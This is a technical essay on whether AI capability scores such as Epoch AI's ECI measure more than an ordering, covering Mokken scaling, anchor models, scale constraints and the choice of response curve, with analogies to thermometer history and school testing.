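Larroulet Philippi (2024), in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, distinguishes two easily confused reasons why a procedure might give only an order. The procedure may be too crude to measure distances that the attribute does have, as with a device that can only tell hotter from colder. Or the attribute may have no distances, so no procedure could measure them.

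Michell came to defend the stronger claim about psychological attributes, arguing that equal differences must be differences of the same kind. Larroulet Philippi illustrates this with depression. One patient may be more depressed than another because of greater anxiety, and a third may be more depressed still because of suicidal thoughts. The sizes of these two differences may not be comparable. The same could be true of capability, since one new model may improve on its predecessor mainly by knowing more facts, and the next mainly by reasoning for longer.

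Larroulet Philippi thinks this argument need not persuade optimists, because they can reject Michell's description of what they are trying to measure. Temperature also began as a matter of more and less, and measuring it quantitatively took centuries of work on theory and instruments. But he adds that optimists have a lot of work to do to justify the comparison. Lewis also leaves open the possibility that AI measurement could develop as temperature measurement did. He points out, though, that early thermometers differed only slightly in how they spaced temperatures, while the ECI and time horizons show quite different patterns of progress.

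### How Mokken scaling orders models

Researchers who want a testable model without assumed distances can use Mokken scaling, which the political scientist Robert Mokken introduced in 1971. It keeps the idea of a hidden trait but makes only three assumptions:

- **One trait.** A single ability accounts for the differences in success.
- **Local independence.** Among models of equal ability, success on one question doesn't make success on another more or less likely.
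- **Monotonicity.** On every question, the chance of success never falls as ability rises.

The curves can have any rising shape, and curves for different questions can cross. In a stricter version, the curves cannot cross, so the questions have the same order of difficulty for every model.

These assumptions have consequences that researchers can check. On each question, for instance, the success rate should not fall as models' scores on the remaining questions rise. Another check counts the models that solve a harder question but fail an easier one:

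H = 1 − (observed number of such models / number expected by chance)

Suppose 80 of 100 models solve one question and 40 solve another. If the results were unrelated, about 8 models would solve only the harder question. The "scalability coefficient" is 1 minus the actual number of such models divided by the expected number, so if only 2 models do this, it is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. A perfect order gives 1 and unrelated results give about 0. Researchers usually require at least 0.3. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) uses coefficients of this type to look for faulty benchmark questions.

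None of these checks can show how far apart two abilities are. As with ADeLe's demand levels, we can change the spacing freely as long as the order stays the same. We can replace each ability θ with g(θ), where g is any increasing function, and the predictions will not change if we redraw every response curve to match. A logistic model rules out most such changes because the redrawn curves would no longer be logistic.

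The order is still useful. When all models take the same questions, those with more correct answers tend to have higher ability, whatever the shape of the curves. Models that share no test can sometimes be ordered too. For example, GPT-4o mini scored higher than LLaMA-65B on GSM8K and lower than GPT-5 on OTIS Mock AIME. If both benchmarks test the same trait and random error is small, GPT-5 ranks above LLaMA-65B. This order doesn't depend on the benchmarks' slopes, although the size of the gap does.

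But some pairs of models have no such link. If GPT-4o mini loses to one model on one test and to another model on a different test, its results don't show which of those two models is better. The ECI still gives both a number, and their order may then depend on the assumed curve.

Lewis sees an uncomfortable choice between Rasch and Mokken scaling. Rasch scaling gives equal units for the tendency to answer selected questions, which isn't quite the capability people care about. Mokken scaling can include a wider range of questions but gives no units.

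### What happened with school tests

Education researchers face the same problem when they measure how much children learn over several years. Eight-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds can't usefully take the same test, so researchers give neighbouring grades some questions in common and use a statistical model to link the results. Lewis considers this "vertical scaling" the closest human counterpart to the ECI. He reports that some methods stretch the upper part of the scale while others compress it, and that there is little evidence to show which is right.

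The choice can change the conclusion, as in an invented example that compares a weak and a strong pupil in grade 3 with a weak and a strong pupil in grade 8.

| Scale | Grade 3 scores | Gap | Grade 8 scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 and 9 | 5 | 16 and 25 | 9 |
| Square root | 2 and 3 | 1 | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| Logarithm | 1.39 and 2.20 | 0.81 | 2.77 and 3.22 | 0.45 |

The four pupils are in the same order on every scale, but the gap between weak and strong pupils widens on the original scale, stays constant on the square-root scale and narrows on the logarithmic scale.

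The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013) that the choice of scale can affect real findings. They used reading scores from two American surveys, covering children from the start of kindergarten to third grade. On the surveys' own scales, the gap between black and white children grew over these years. Plausible rescalings that kept the children in the same order reversed this growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other.

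Some findings about groups don't depend on the scale. If one group has a larger share of its members above every possible cut-off, it has the higher average on every order-preserving scale. The size of its lead, and whether the lead is growing, can still depend on the scale.

School tests also have better data than the ECI. Lewis notes that a bank of test questions for people may contain hundreds of items, each tried by thousands of people. The ECI has far fewer benchmarks and models, and most models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks. If researchers can't use vertical scaling to settle whether children's abilities spread out or converge, they probably can't use the ECI to settle such questions about models.

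Some rescalings are still more believable than others. Lewis accepts that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in, say, the ECI raised to the 250th power. He also found that models' ECIs correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks, so replacing the scores with ranks barely changes the overall pattern. But he doesn't recommend ranks as a scale, because they depend on release schedules. A company that released 100 small upgrades instead of one large one would appear, by rank, to make 100 times as much progress.

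### What to use instead

People can often compare large gaps without a numerical scale. Lewis's example is democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Such judgements give more information than a ranking, and a claim that progress has sped up needs only a comparison of gaps. They become unreliable when the gaps are similar in size or the cases differ in several ways. It is hard to say, for example, whether Turkey is closer to China or to Norway, or whether Singapore is more democratic than Serbia.

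Lewis would replace many questions about capability with narrower ones. To judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, for example, he would look at the number of attacks, insurance premiums, reports of software flaws and the results of hacking tests. Each has its own units, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give it. Lizka proposes tracking milestones, placing sample outputs from old and new models side by side, and measuring how much faster people work with AI. She also accepts METR's time horizons as a fairly natural unit. Lewis doesn't, because the same number of hours can represent very different gains in capability.

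He thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI as a whole. The price people will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. A doubling of unemployment would also matter to people in a way that an ECI of 300 might not.

Money has a true zero and equal units, but it is an imperfect measure of capability, just as running speed is an imperfect measure of football ability. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product. Time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers, by Lewis's account, found effects ranging from a 20% loss of productivity to a 20% gain. Economic effects may also arrive too late to serve as a warning. Extrapolating a trend can be unsafe even when its units are sound. One reader of the essay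 remarked that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

### Prediction without proven intervals

Defenders of capability scores can reply that a scale doesn't need proven intervals to be useful. The ECI's equation predicts benchmark scores, and people can check those predictions. If someone replaced every ECI with its exponential and rewrote the equation to match, the predictions would stay the same. The reply therefore holds for any use with an observable result, such as estimating a missing benchmark score or choosing a model for a task.

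Lewis explains that ordinary statistics such as averages and regressions often give the right direction even when the scale is somewhat distorted. If one policy averages 3.7 and another 3.3 on a five-point scale of agreement, people probably prefer the first, although the difference of 0.4 has no clear meaning.

Forecasts are a harder case, because a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another. Suppose the longest time horizon is one hour in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. Someone who expects another doubling will forecast eight hours, while someone who expects another two-hour gain will forecast six. The fourth year's result can show which rule forecasts better. If it is eight hours, doublings are the better unit for forecasting horizons, but it doesn't follow that each doubling adds the same amount of capability.

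The reply doesn't cover statements about gaps, such as that one company's lead has halved or that each tenfold increase in compute adds less capability than the last. These statements don't correspond to anything observable until someone chooses a scale. A supporter of the ordinal view could accept that one gap is larger than another if it stays larger under every plausible rescaling. This is more likely for the difference between two decades of progress than between two successive releases.

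## What anchors and scale constraints fix, and what they leave open

Some of the choices behind a capability score are harmless. Epoch AI could have set GPT-5's ECI at 500 instead of 150 without changing how any two gaps between scores compare. The spacing of the scores does affect those comparisons, and fixing the values of one or two models doesn't determine how far apart the others should be.

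### Two choices the data can't make

In the logistic equation, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends only on α(C − D), the slope times the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding a constant d to every capability and every difficulty leaves this quantity unchanged:

α((C + d) − (D + d)) = α(C − D)

So does dividing every capability and difficulty by a number k and multiplying every slope by k:

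kα(C/k − D/k) = α(C − D)

For example, a model with a capability of 2 has an expected score of σ(1.5 × (2 − 1)), or 82%, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1.5. If we divide the capability and difficulty by k = 2 and multiply the slope by 2, the capability becomes 1, the difficulty 0.5 and the slope 3, and the expected score is still 82%.

More benchmark results can't distinguish between these versions, because they all predict the same score for every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that k can be any number except zero. A negative k would reverse the scale, putting GPT-5 below GPT-4 and making every slope negative, without changing the predictions. Requiring slopes to be positive rules out a negative k.

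To get a single set of numbers, someone has to choose a zero and a unit. That is why the 2025 fit estimated only 253 of its 255 parameters (capabilities, difficulties and slopes).

One can make these choices with anchors or with scale constraints. An anchor is a model, benchmark or human group with a fixed value. A scale constraint is a rule that the fitted numbers must satisfy together, such as difficulties summing to zero.

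### Anchors and constraints in use

Besides Epoch AI's scores, there is a capability scale from economics. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) fitted it for *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, which studies how quickly AI models lose revenue to newer rivals. They fitted their own scale because Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, rescales its index whenever it revises the benchmarks.

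| Capability score | Zero | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | WinoGrande has difficulty 0 | WinoGrande has slope 1 |
| ECI, during the fit | Difficulties sum to 0 | Slopes have a geometric mean of 1 |
| ECI, as published | Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 | GPT-5 is 20 points higher |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o of May 2024 is at 0 | One standard deviation of capability across models with a price |

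On Ho and colleagues' scale, a model with a capability of 0 is expected to score 50% on WinoGrande, and a model one unit higher is expected to score 73%. This gives the numbers a meaning, although few people have a sense of how hard WinoGrande is.

Under the constraints that Epoch AI uses during the fit, models' scores depend on which benchmarks are included. Suppose three benchmarks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and Epoch AI adds a much harder one with a difficulty of 4. The average difficulty is now 1, so to make the difficulties sum to zero, every difficulty and every capability has to fall by 1, and all the models would appear to have got worse. Adding a very steep benchmark would raise the geometric mean of the slopes, and bringing it back to 1 would stretch all the gaps between models. Epoch AI removes both effects by converting the results to a scale on which two chosen models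 keep fixed scores.

Zhang and colleagues' unit is the standard deviation of capability across the models for sale, so it can change when new models are released. If three models have capabilities of 0, 2 and 4, their standard deviation is 1.63, and the weakest model is 1.2 units below the middle one. If developers then release six more models with a capability of 2, the standard deviation falls to 0.94 and the same gap becomes 2.1 units. This does no harm within one fit, but it would make units from different periods hard to compare.

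### From raw scores to ECI points

The 2025 raw scores show how the published anchors work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its June 2024 version, had a raw capability of 1.81, and GPT-5 at high effort had 2.65. Setting these at 130 and 150 spreads 20 points over 0.84 raw units, so each raw unit is worth 23.8 points:

converted score = 130 + 23.8 × (C − 1.81)

GPT-4, with a raw capability of 1.60, scores 125. The last column below uses different anchors, with GPT-4 at 0 and GPT-5 at 100.

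| Model | Raw capability | Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 130, GPT-5 = 150 | GPT-4 = 0, GPT-5 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 125.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 130.0 | 20 |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 141.2 | 65 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 146.7 | 87 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 150.0 | 100 |

These conversions only illustrate the method. Epoch AI's published scores differ somewhat because they come from newer data.

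The gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is four times the gap from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every column: 0.84 against 0.21, 20 against 5, and 80 against 20. This holds for any anchors. If C′ = aC + b, then b disappears when one score is subtracted from another, and a disappears when one gap is divided by another:

(C′₁ − C′₂) / (C′₃ − C′₄) = (C₁ − C₂) / (C₃ − C₄)

The size of a gap in points depends on the anchors. Suppose GPT-5 does well on some new benchmarks and its raw capability rises by 0.1, while every other model's stays the same. GPT-5 must remain at 150, so 20 points now cover 0.94 raw units, and each raw unit equals 21.3 points instead of 23.8. All the gaps between other models shrink by about 11%. The gap between o1 and o3 falls from 5.5 points to 4.9, and GPT-4 rises from 125.0 to 125.5. GPT-5's improvement shows only in its lead over o3, which grows from 3.3 points to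 5.1.

A trend of 0.55 raw units a year would also fall from 13.1 points a year to 11.7, but this would not be evidence that progress had slowed. Comparing the pace of progress in two periods requires scores for both periods from the same release of the index.

Using the wrong anchor has a similar effect. In 2026 Anthropic began publishing its own version of the ECI, which adds results from internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that the first version set the wrong model at 130, because Anthropic had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic corrected this in its next release. On the 2025 raw scores, where the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.97, the same mistake would make one raw unit equal 29.4 points. GPT-4 would fall from 125 to 119, and a model one raw unit above GPT-5 would rise from 174 to 179. Progress would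 look faster, but the ratios between gaps would not change.

### Why anchor models have no error bars

The Bayesian fit produces many possible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, called draws. Epoch AI converts each draw separately so that the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. Suppose the anchors' raw capabilities are 1.8 and 2.6 in one draw and 1.7 and 2.7 in another, and a third model's are 2.4 and 2.5. After conversion, the third model scores 145 in the first draw and 146 in the second, while the anchors score 130 and 150 in both.

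The published scale fixes the two anchor models' scores by definition, so those scores have no uncertainty, although the models' raw capabilities are as uncertain as any other model's. The uncertainty interval for every other model describes its position relative to the two anchors.

Uncertainty about the anchors matters most for models that score far from them. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If GPT-5's raw lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 5% larger than estimated, and nothing else changed, that gap would shrink to about 42 points. A model at 140 would drop by only about half a point.

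Fixed anchors can also hide differences between fields. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* presents separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, each of which also sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If models had gained twice as much in mathematics as in software engineering between those two releases, both indices would still show a gain of 20 points. Epoch AI therefore warns against using the indices to compare long-term progress between fields. They can still show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, or that capability in a field has jumped suddenly.

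### Why old scores move

A model's ECI can change even if nobody retests it. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results can change the estimated difficulty and slope of a benchmark the model took, and therefore the model's estimated capability. New results can also change the raw scores of the two anchor models, which stretches or compresses the whole scale. Epoch AI says it may also revisit the choice of anchors.

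If only the zero and the unit of a scale have changed, plotting many models' old scores against their new ones gives a straight line. If the points don't lie on a line, the relative spacing of the models has changed too. The relative spacing of o1-mini, o1 and o3 changed between two releases of the ECI.

Choosing a different anchor for the same data should therefore have no effect on the ratios between gaps. But when Ho and colleagues replaced WinoGrande with other benchmarks, and also tried anchoring two models instead, they found some variation, though it was usually very small. The L2 penalty in their fit could explain this. In the formula that Epoch AI gives for its earlier method, the penalty for M models and B benchmarks is

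0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × (Σα² + ΣD² + ΣC²)

Unlike the predictions, the penalty depends on the zero and the unit. Two models with capabilities of 1 and 2 contribute 1 + 4 = 5 to the last sum. Moving the zero so that their capabilities are 2 and 3 raises this to 13. The penalty pulls every estimate towards zero, so it pulls strong models down if the zero is at an easy benchmark and weak models up if the zero is at a hard one. If the unit were instead set by giving a benchmark five times as steep a slope of 1, all the capabilities would be five times as large and their squares 25 times as large.

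A rough calculation suggests that the effect is the right size. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the factor in front of the sums is about 0.0004. If the benchmark estimates stay fixed, the penalty lowers the capability of a model at 2.5 by about 0.001 when the model has four scores near 50% on benchmarks with a slope of 2. If the four scores are near 98% instead, where the response curve is almost flat, the reduction is about 0.11, or nearly three ECI points. Moving the zero to the model's own level would remove the reduction in both cases. Changing the anchor would therefore hardly move most models, but it would noticeably move a few with scores near the limits.

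This makes the penalty a plausible explanation, but Ho and colleagues didn't report a fit without it, which would have tested this directly. Their description also suggests that they set the zero by shifting the estimates after the fit. If so, only the choice of unit could have affected the fit, not the choice of zero. The current ECI largely avoids the problem because its flat priors make a shifted set of capabilities and difficulties as plausible as the original set.

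### Human groups as reference points

The ECI had no human baseline at its launch, according to the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, later collected people's scores on the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' data, added human groups to that data as if they were models, and estimated a capability for each group.

| Group | Raw capability | Average human = 0, domain expert = 100 |
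|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 0 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 50 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 100 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 122 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 200 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the domain experts, and GPT-5, at 2.81, fell between the experts and the committee. These comparisons are easier to understand than the raw 2.81 alone. That score isn't directly comparable with Ho and colleagues' 2.65 for GPT-5, because the benchmarks differ. The zero and unit may differ too, because the group left eight benchmarks that people find easy out of its main analysis, and its list of such tests includes WinoGrande.

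The human groups don't fix the raw scale, because the fit estimates their positions just as it estimates the models' positions. But they could serve as anchors, as they do in the last column, and GPT-5 would then be at 114.

Such a scale would depend on very little data. Most groups have only two to four scores. The top performer's two scores come from two different people, a leading player of a geography game and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist's 90% was for the whole MATH benchmark, while the models' scores were for its hardest level. The skilled generalists' score on MATH came from one doctoral student.

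The choice of benchmarks can even reverse the order of the human groups. With all 38 benchmarks included, the average human scored above the domain experts, because ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. Anchoring the average human at 0 and the expert at 100 would then reverse the scale, as a negative k does. Estimating several abilities for each person and model might avoid this, but would leave no single score to anchor.

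### What makes an anchor stay put

Thermometer makers faced a similar problem. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standards, so nobody could tell what the degrees meant. The solution was to use fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the freezing and boiling of water. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, describes how hard it was to make sure these points were fixed. Water can superheat, for instance, or get hotter than its usual boiling point without boiling. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) attributes the eventual success to careful control of such conditions.

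A particular version of a language model is a good anchor in one respect, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change after release. But it may not stay available. Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically stop serving a version after sixteen months. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is well past the typical lifetime, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has just reached it. Once a developer withdraws an anchor model, outside researchers can't test it on new benchmarks, so its position relative to new models depends entirely on old results and the models that link those results to newer ones.

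A benchmark lasts longer, but using one to fix the unit means relying on its slope. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) give some reason for caution in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*. They used the answers of about 100 language models to estimate the difficulty and slope of each question in two benchmarks, separately for each language version. They then measured how similarly the questions ranked across languages, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 are what chance would produce. On school mathematics problems, agreement was 0.53 for difficulties but only 0.19 for slopes. The slope of a whole benchmark may be steadier than these slopes of single questions.

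Dhar and colleagues used the most stable quarter of the questions as anchors to line up the difficulties from different languages. Anchors in a large set can be checked against each other. If one question becomes much harder in Swahili but the other anchors don't, its translation is probably at fault. Two anchors can't be checked this way, because a straight line fits any two values exactly.

### Mercury, alcohol and the space between

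A more basic problem is that even perfect fixed points don't determine the readings between them. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer may both read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. As Mapping Ignorance explains, they may still disagree anywhere in between, because the two liquids expand differently.

A hypothetical pair of liquids shows how large the disagreement can be. Suppose that when thermometer A reads t, the liquid in thermometer B has expanded in proportion to t + 0.002t². Thermometer B's maker divides the distance between the two fixed points into 100 equal degrees.

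| Thermometer A | Thermometer B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 45.8 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 233 |

Both thermometers always give the hotter of two objects the higher reading. The rises from 0 to 50 and from 50 to 100 are equal on A, but on B the second rise is larger. The readings differ by 4 degrees halfway between the fixed points and by 33 degrees at 200.

The same rule can stretch the ECI if 130 and 150 take the place of freezing and boiling, so that both anchors keep their values. A model at 140 moves only to 139.2, but Claude Fable 5.2 moves from 174 to about 183, which widens its lead over GPT-5 from 24 points to 33. The ranking doesn't change, and the predicted benchmark scores stay the same if the response curves are redrawn to match. All the newest record-setting models are above 150, where the anchors constrain spacing least.

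In *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, Choi (2026) describes an origin and a unit as the two things that have to be fixed from outside the data. But fixing them is enough only if the response curve has already been chosen. Otherwise, any strictly increasing change to the latent scale that leaves the anchors in place fits the data equally well once the response curve is adjusted to match, so there are endless ways to space the scores between any two anchors.

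A third anchor wouldn't help, because anyone fixing Claude Fable 5.2 at 170 would first need a reason to choose 170 over 180. With enough anchors, every gap between scores would be set by whoever chose the anchor values.

### What a theory of capability would have to supply

Physicists eventually had better reasons to prefer some thermometers, including agreement between different methods. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, a device that produces an electric current when its two metal junctions are at different temperatures. NYU's slides report that he got −40.5°C and that six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of this. The expansion of air, the expansion of alcohol and the current all seemed proportional to each other down to the temperature of his coldest mixture, and three unrelated effects would be unlikely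 to share the same distortion.

Capability scores have some agreement of this kind. Ho and colleagues' scores were roughly linear in the logarithm of time horizons, but both methods use a logistic curve, so they are less independent than the expansion of air and an electric current.

A relationship with something that already has a unit would be stronger evidence, and training compute is an obvious candidate. Ho and colleagues assumed that among models built in the same way, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

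C = k ln F + b

Here F is the number of computing operations used in training, b reflects the quality of the training method, and k (not the same as the k above) is the gain from more compute. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. Multiplying compute by ten added about 0.41 units of capability in the first family, 0.46 in LLaMA 2 and 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1. They couldn't explain why the LLaMA 3.1 figure was so much lower.

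A straight-line relationship in every family would be a good reason to prefer this spacing to a stretched one, on which the lines would bend. But four models per family are too few to show this convincingly. There is also no established reason for capability to follow the logarithm of compute rather than some other function of it. Without one, choosing the scale that makes the lines straight would be another convention.

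Zhang and colleagues offer a link to what buyers do. In their theory, the rate at which a model loses its share of revenue is

rate of loss = sensitivity of demand to capability × growth in rivals' capability

Doubling all the capability scores doubles the growth and halves the sensitivity, so the choice of unit doesn't affect the predicted rate of loss. Moving the zero changes neither growth nor sensitivity. On average, the formula matched the observed rates of loss across twelve uses of AI on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many developers' models. But the scale's equal steps depend on the assumed model of how buyers choose, in which a one-unit advantage has the same effect on demand anywhere on the scale. Among leading models, the weekly rate of loss was more than three times as high in programming as in role-play, and it was zero in translation.

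Physicists finally settled the matter for temperature with theory. In the theory of ideal gases, pressure and volume vary linearly with absolute temperature, so gas thermometers approximate it well. In thermodynamics, the definition of temperature doesn't depend on any particular substance. The ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives off at the other.

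A comparable theory of capability would need to define capability without relying on any particular set of benchmarks, and explain why benchmark scores respond to it as they do. Experiments could then show that an anchor's value was wrong, as they did for the boiling point of water at normal pressure, which is now put at about 99.97°C instead of 100°C. Without such a theory, no experiment could show that GPT-5 isn't at 150, because the scale sets that value by definition.

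### Whether capability has a natural zero

Temperature also has a natural zero, which is absolute zero rather than the freezing point of water. Choi proposes a natural zero for ability, under the slogan "Origin before unit". It is the "ignorance level" for a given set of tasks, at which a test-taker can't do any of them. The logistic curve has no such point, because the chance of success approaches zero only as ability falls toward minus infinity, and distances can't be measured from there.

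Choi therefore cuts the curve off at a finite point and rescales what remains:

P = [σ(α(θ − β)) − σ(−αβ)] / [σ(α(L − β)) − σ(−αβ)]

θ is ability, while α and β set the steepness and position of the curve. When θ is 0, the top of the fraction is zero, so the chance of success is zero. When θ equals L, the top and bottom are the same, so success is certain. With L = 1, ability runs from ignorance at 0 to mastery at 1. Letting L grow without limit removes the ceiling but keeps the zero. Choi calls the result a ratio scale.

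In Choi's simulations, the version that runs from 0 to 1 measured ability no better than ordinary item response theory. Its scale also depended less on the tasks than its definition suggests. Choi placed the same 200 test-takers in populations of increasing average ability and refitted the model for each population. Their true abilities stayed the same, but their estimated abilities shifted by 69% of the spread in scores, almost as much as the 71% under item response theory. Using only the easier or harder half of the tasks shifted the average estimate by at most 1.5%. The prior distribution fixed the scale, because the fit assumed much the same range of abilities in every population. Keeping the task parameters fixed across populations would prevent most of the shift between them.

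The two ends of the scale also don't determine its middle. In data from a section of an American law school admission test, someone halfway between ignorance and mastery had an expected score of 78%, partly because of guessing. Choi compares this to the early thermometers, with the mix of question difficulties playing the role of the liquid. As with ADeLe's demand levels, a true zero doesn't determine the spacing either. Squaring every ability leaves 0 at 0 but turns "twice as able" into "four times as able".

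For language models, the zero would also depend on the choice of tasks. If the only tasks were FrontierMath problems, OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 would both be at zero. Adding easy reading questions that only GPT-2 can answer would lift GPT-2 above zero, and adding still easier ones would lift the first GPT too. A natural zero for general capability would require a definite list of all the tasks that count, and there is no agreed list.

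## Whether the shape of the response curve is a finding or a convention

Two anchors fix the zero and the unit of a capability score, and the response curve sets the relative spacing of models. Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark with a slope of 1. The logistic curve places them 0, 1 and 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so the gaps are equal. If expected scores instead rose linearly with capability, the gaps would be proportional to 23 and 15 percentage points, making the second about 0.65 times the first.

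| Response curve | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.65 |
| Lopsided, quick to approach 100%: 1 − exp(−eˣ) | 0.76 |
| Cumulative normal (the running total of a bell curve) | 0.92 |
| Logistic | 1.00 |
| Lopsided, slow to approach 100%: exp(−e⁻ˣ) | 1.14 |

All five curves put the models in the same order, and results from this benchmark alone give no reason to prefer any of them.

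### Two curves that fit about equally well

Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve partly because it is simple and partly because benchmark scores tend to follow a rough S-shape when plotted against training compute or time. To see whether the choice mattered, they refitted their data with a "clipped linear" curve, which rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side.

The logistic curve had an R² of 0.8641 and the clipped linear curve 0.8683, and the two performed similarly in cross-validation. AIC and BIC, two measures of fit that penalize extra parameters, slightly favoured the logistic curve. Both curves have 253 parameters, so the penalty is the same, and the standard formula implies that their mean squared errors on the fitted data differed by only about 1%.

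The straight line and the logistic curve fit similarly because their shapes are close. A line that rises 18 percentage points per unit of capability, cut off at 0% and 100%, stays within six points of a logistic curve with a slope of 1. That gap is smaller than the typical prediction error of about ten points, and the fit can also adjust the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to suit either curve.

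The comparison shows that the 2025 data can't single out the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues compared predictions, not capabilities, so the two curves could still give different scales. The gaps between capabilities can differ a lot near the ceiling. Going from 95% to 99% takes 1.65 units on the logistic curve but only 0.22 on that straight line.

Response curves that look identical on a graph can still imply different capability gaps near perfect scores. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, notes that the logistic and cumulative normal curves, suitably rescaled, never differ by more than one percentage point. But the capability gap between scores of 90% and 99.9% is about 50% larger on the logistic curve. A full fit depends less on such gaps if it includes a harder benchmark on which the same two models score near the middle of the range.

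Some researchers who deliberately fit the wrong curve don't check the spacing of the estimates. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) proposes estimating ability from both the accuracy and the length of a language model's reasoning. In one test, the researchers simulated answers with a logistic curve and fitted their own model, which uses a different curve. They measured only whether the estimates came out in the right order, reasoning that the order should hold even if the curve is wrong.

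### What overlapping benchmarks can settle

According to Birnbaum, the curve of a single question is a convention. If groups of test-takers pass the question at different rates, we can give the groups any ability numbers that rise with those rates, and this choice defines both the scale and the question's curve. The curve of a second question is then a finding, because we have to measure how often each group passes that question.

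The ECI's equation goes further and assumes that all benchmarks share one curve, apart from a shift (the difficulty) and a stretch (the slope). Results can contradict this assumption. In the invented example below, the same three models take three benchmarks, and the last three columns show the second capability gap between models divided by the first, each under a different curve. Under the "odds curve", the odds of success rise linearly with capability.

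| Benchmark | Scores | Straight line | Odds curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50%, 73%, 88% | 0.65 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Hard | 27%, 50%, 73% | 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Hard and steep | 12%, 50%, 88% | 1 | 7.3 | 1 |

Shifting a curve doesn't change the gaps, and stretching it multiplies both gaps by the same factor. So if the benchmarks share a curve shape, the ratio of the gaps must be the same in every row. The first two rows rule out the straight line but not the odds curve, on which capability is the exponential of its logistic value, just as Elo strength is the exponential of Elo rating. The steep benchmark rules out the odds curve too. Unequal slopes violate the Rasch model, but here they help to fix the scale.

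Nine scores don't prove that the logistic curve is right, since any curve that passes through the same five percentages at equal steps would fit them equally well. More models and benchmarks would narrow the choice. Peress (2012), in *Identification of a Semiparametric Item Response Model*, proved the general result that if all items share one curve, the data can determine test-takers' abilities even when the curve's shape isn't known in advance. If each item may have its own curve, the data determine only how test-takers rank on a single ability, as in Mokken scaling. In that case, we could place the three models at 0, 1 and 10 and draw a separate rising curve through each benchmark's scores.

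The spacing of capability scores depends on whether benchmarks share a curve, which there is good reason to doubt. A benchmark's curve is the average of its questions' curves, so its shape depends on how its makers spread the difficulties. Suppose every question has a logistic curve with a slope of 1 and difficulties run evenly from −5 to 5. The benchmark's curve is then almost straight through the middle, with scores of about 50%, 60% and 70% at capabilities of 0, 1 and 2. Converting its scores with a single logistic curve would make the step in capability from 4 to 5 look 1.8 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. A benchmark whose questions all had similar difficulties would not have this distortion.

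Correcting scores for guessing and faulty questions, as Epoch AI does, determines the ends of the curve but not its shape in between. Fitting a separate curve to each question avoids averaging across questions, but the curves might still differ in shape.

### Lord's alternative ability scale

In six sets of test data, Lord (1975), in *The ‘ability’ scale in item characteristic curve theory*, found that harder questions tended to have steeper slopes. He called this an "unpleasant situation" and showed that a different ability scale would remove it. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, gives the formula for Lord's new scale ω, where θ is the original ability:

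ω is proportional to −0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

| θ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω | −1.94 | −1.24 | −0.27 | 1.15 | 3.20 |

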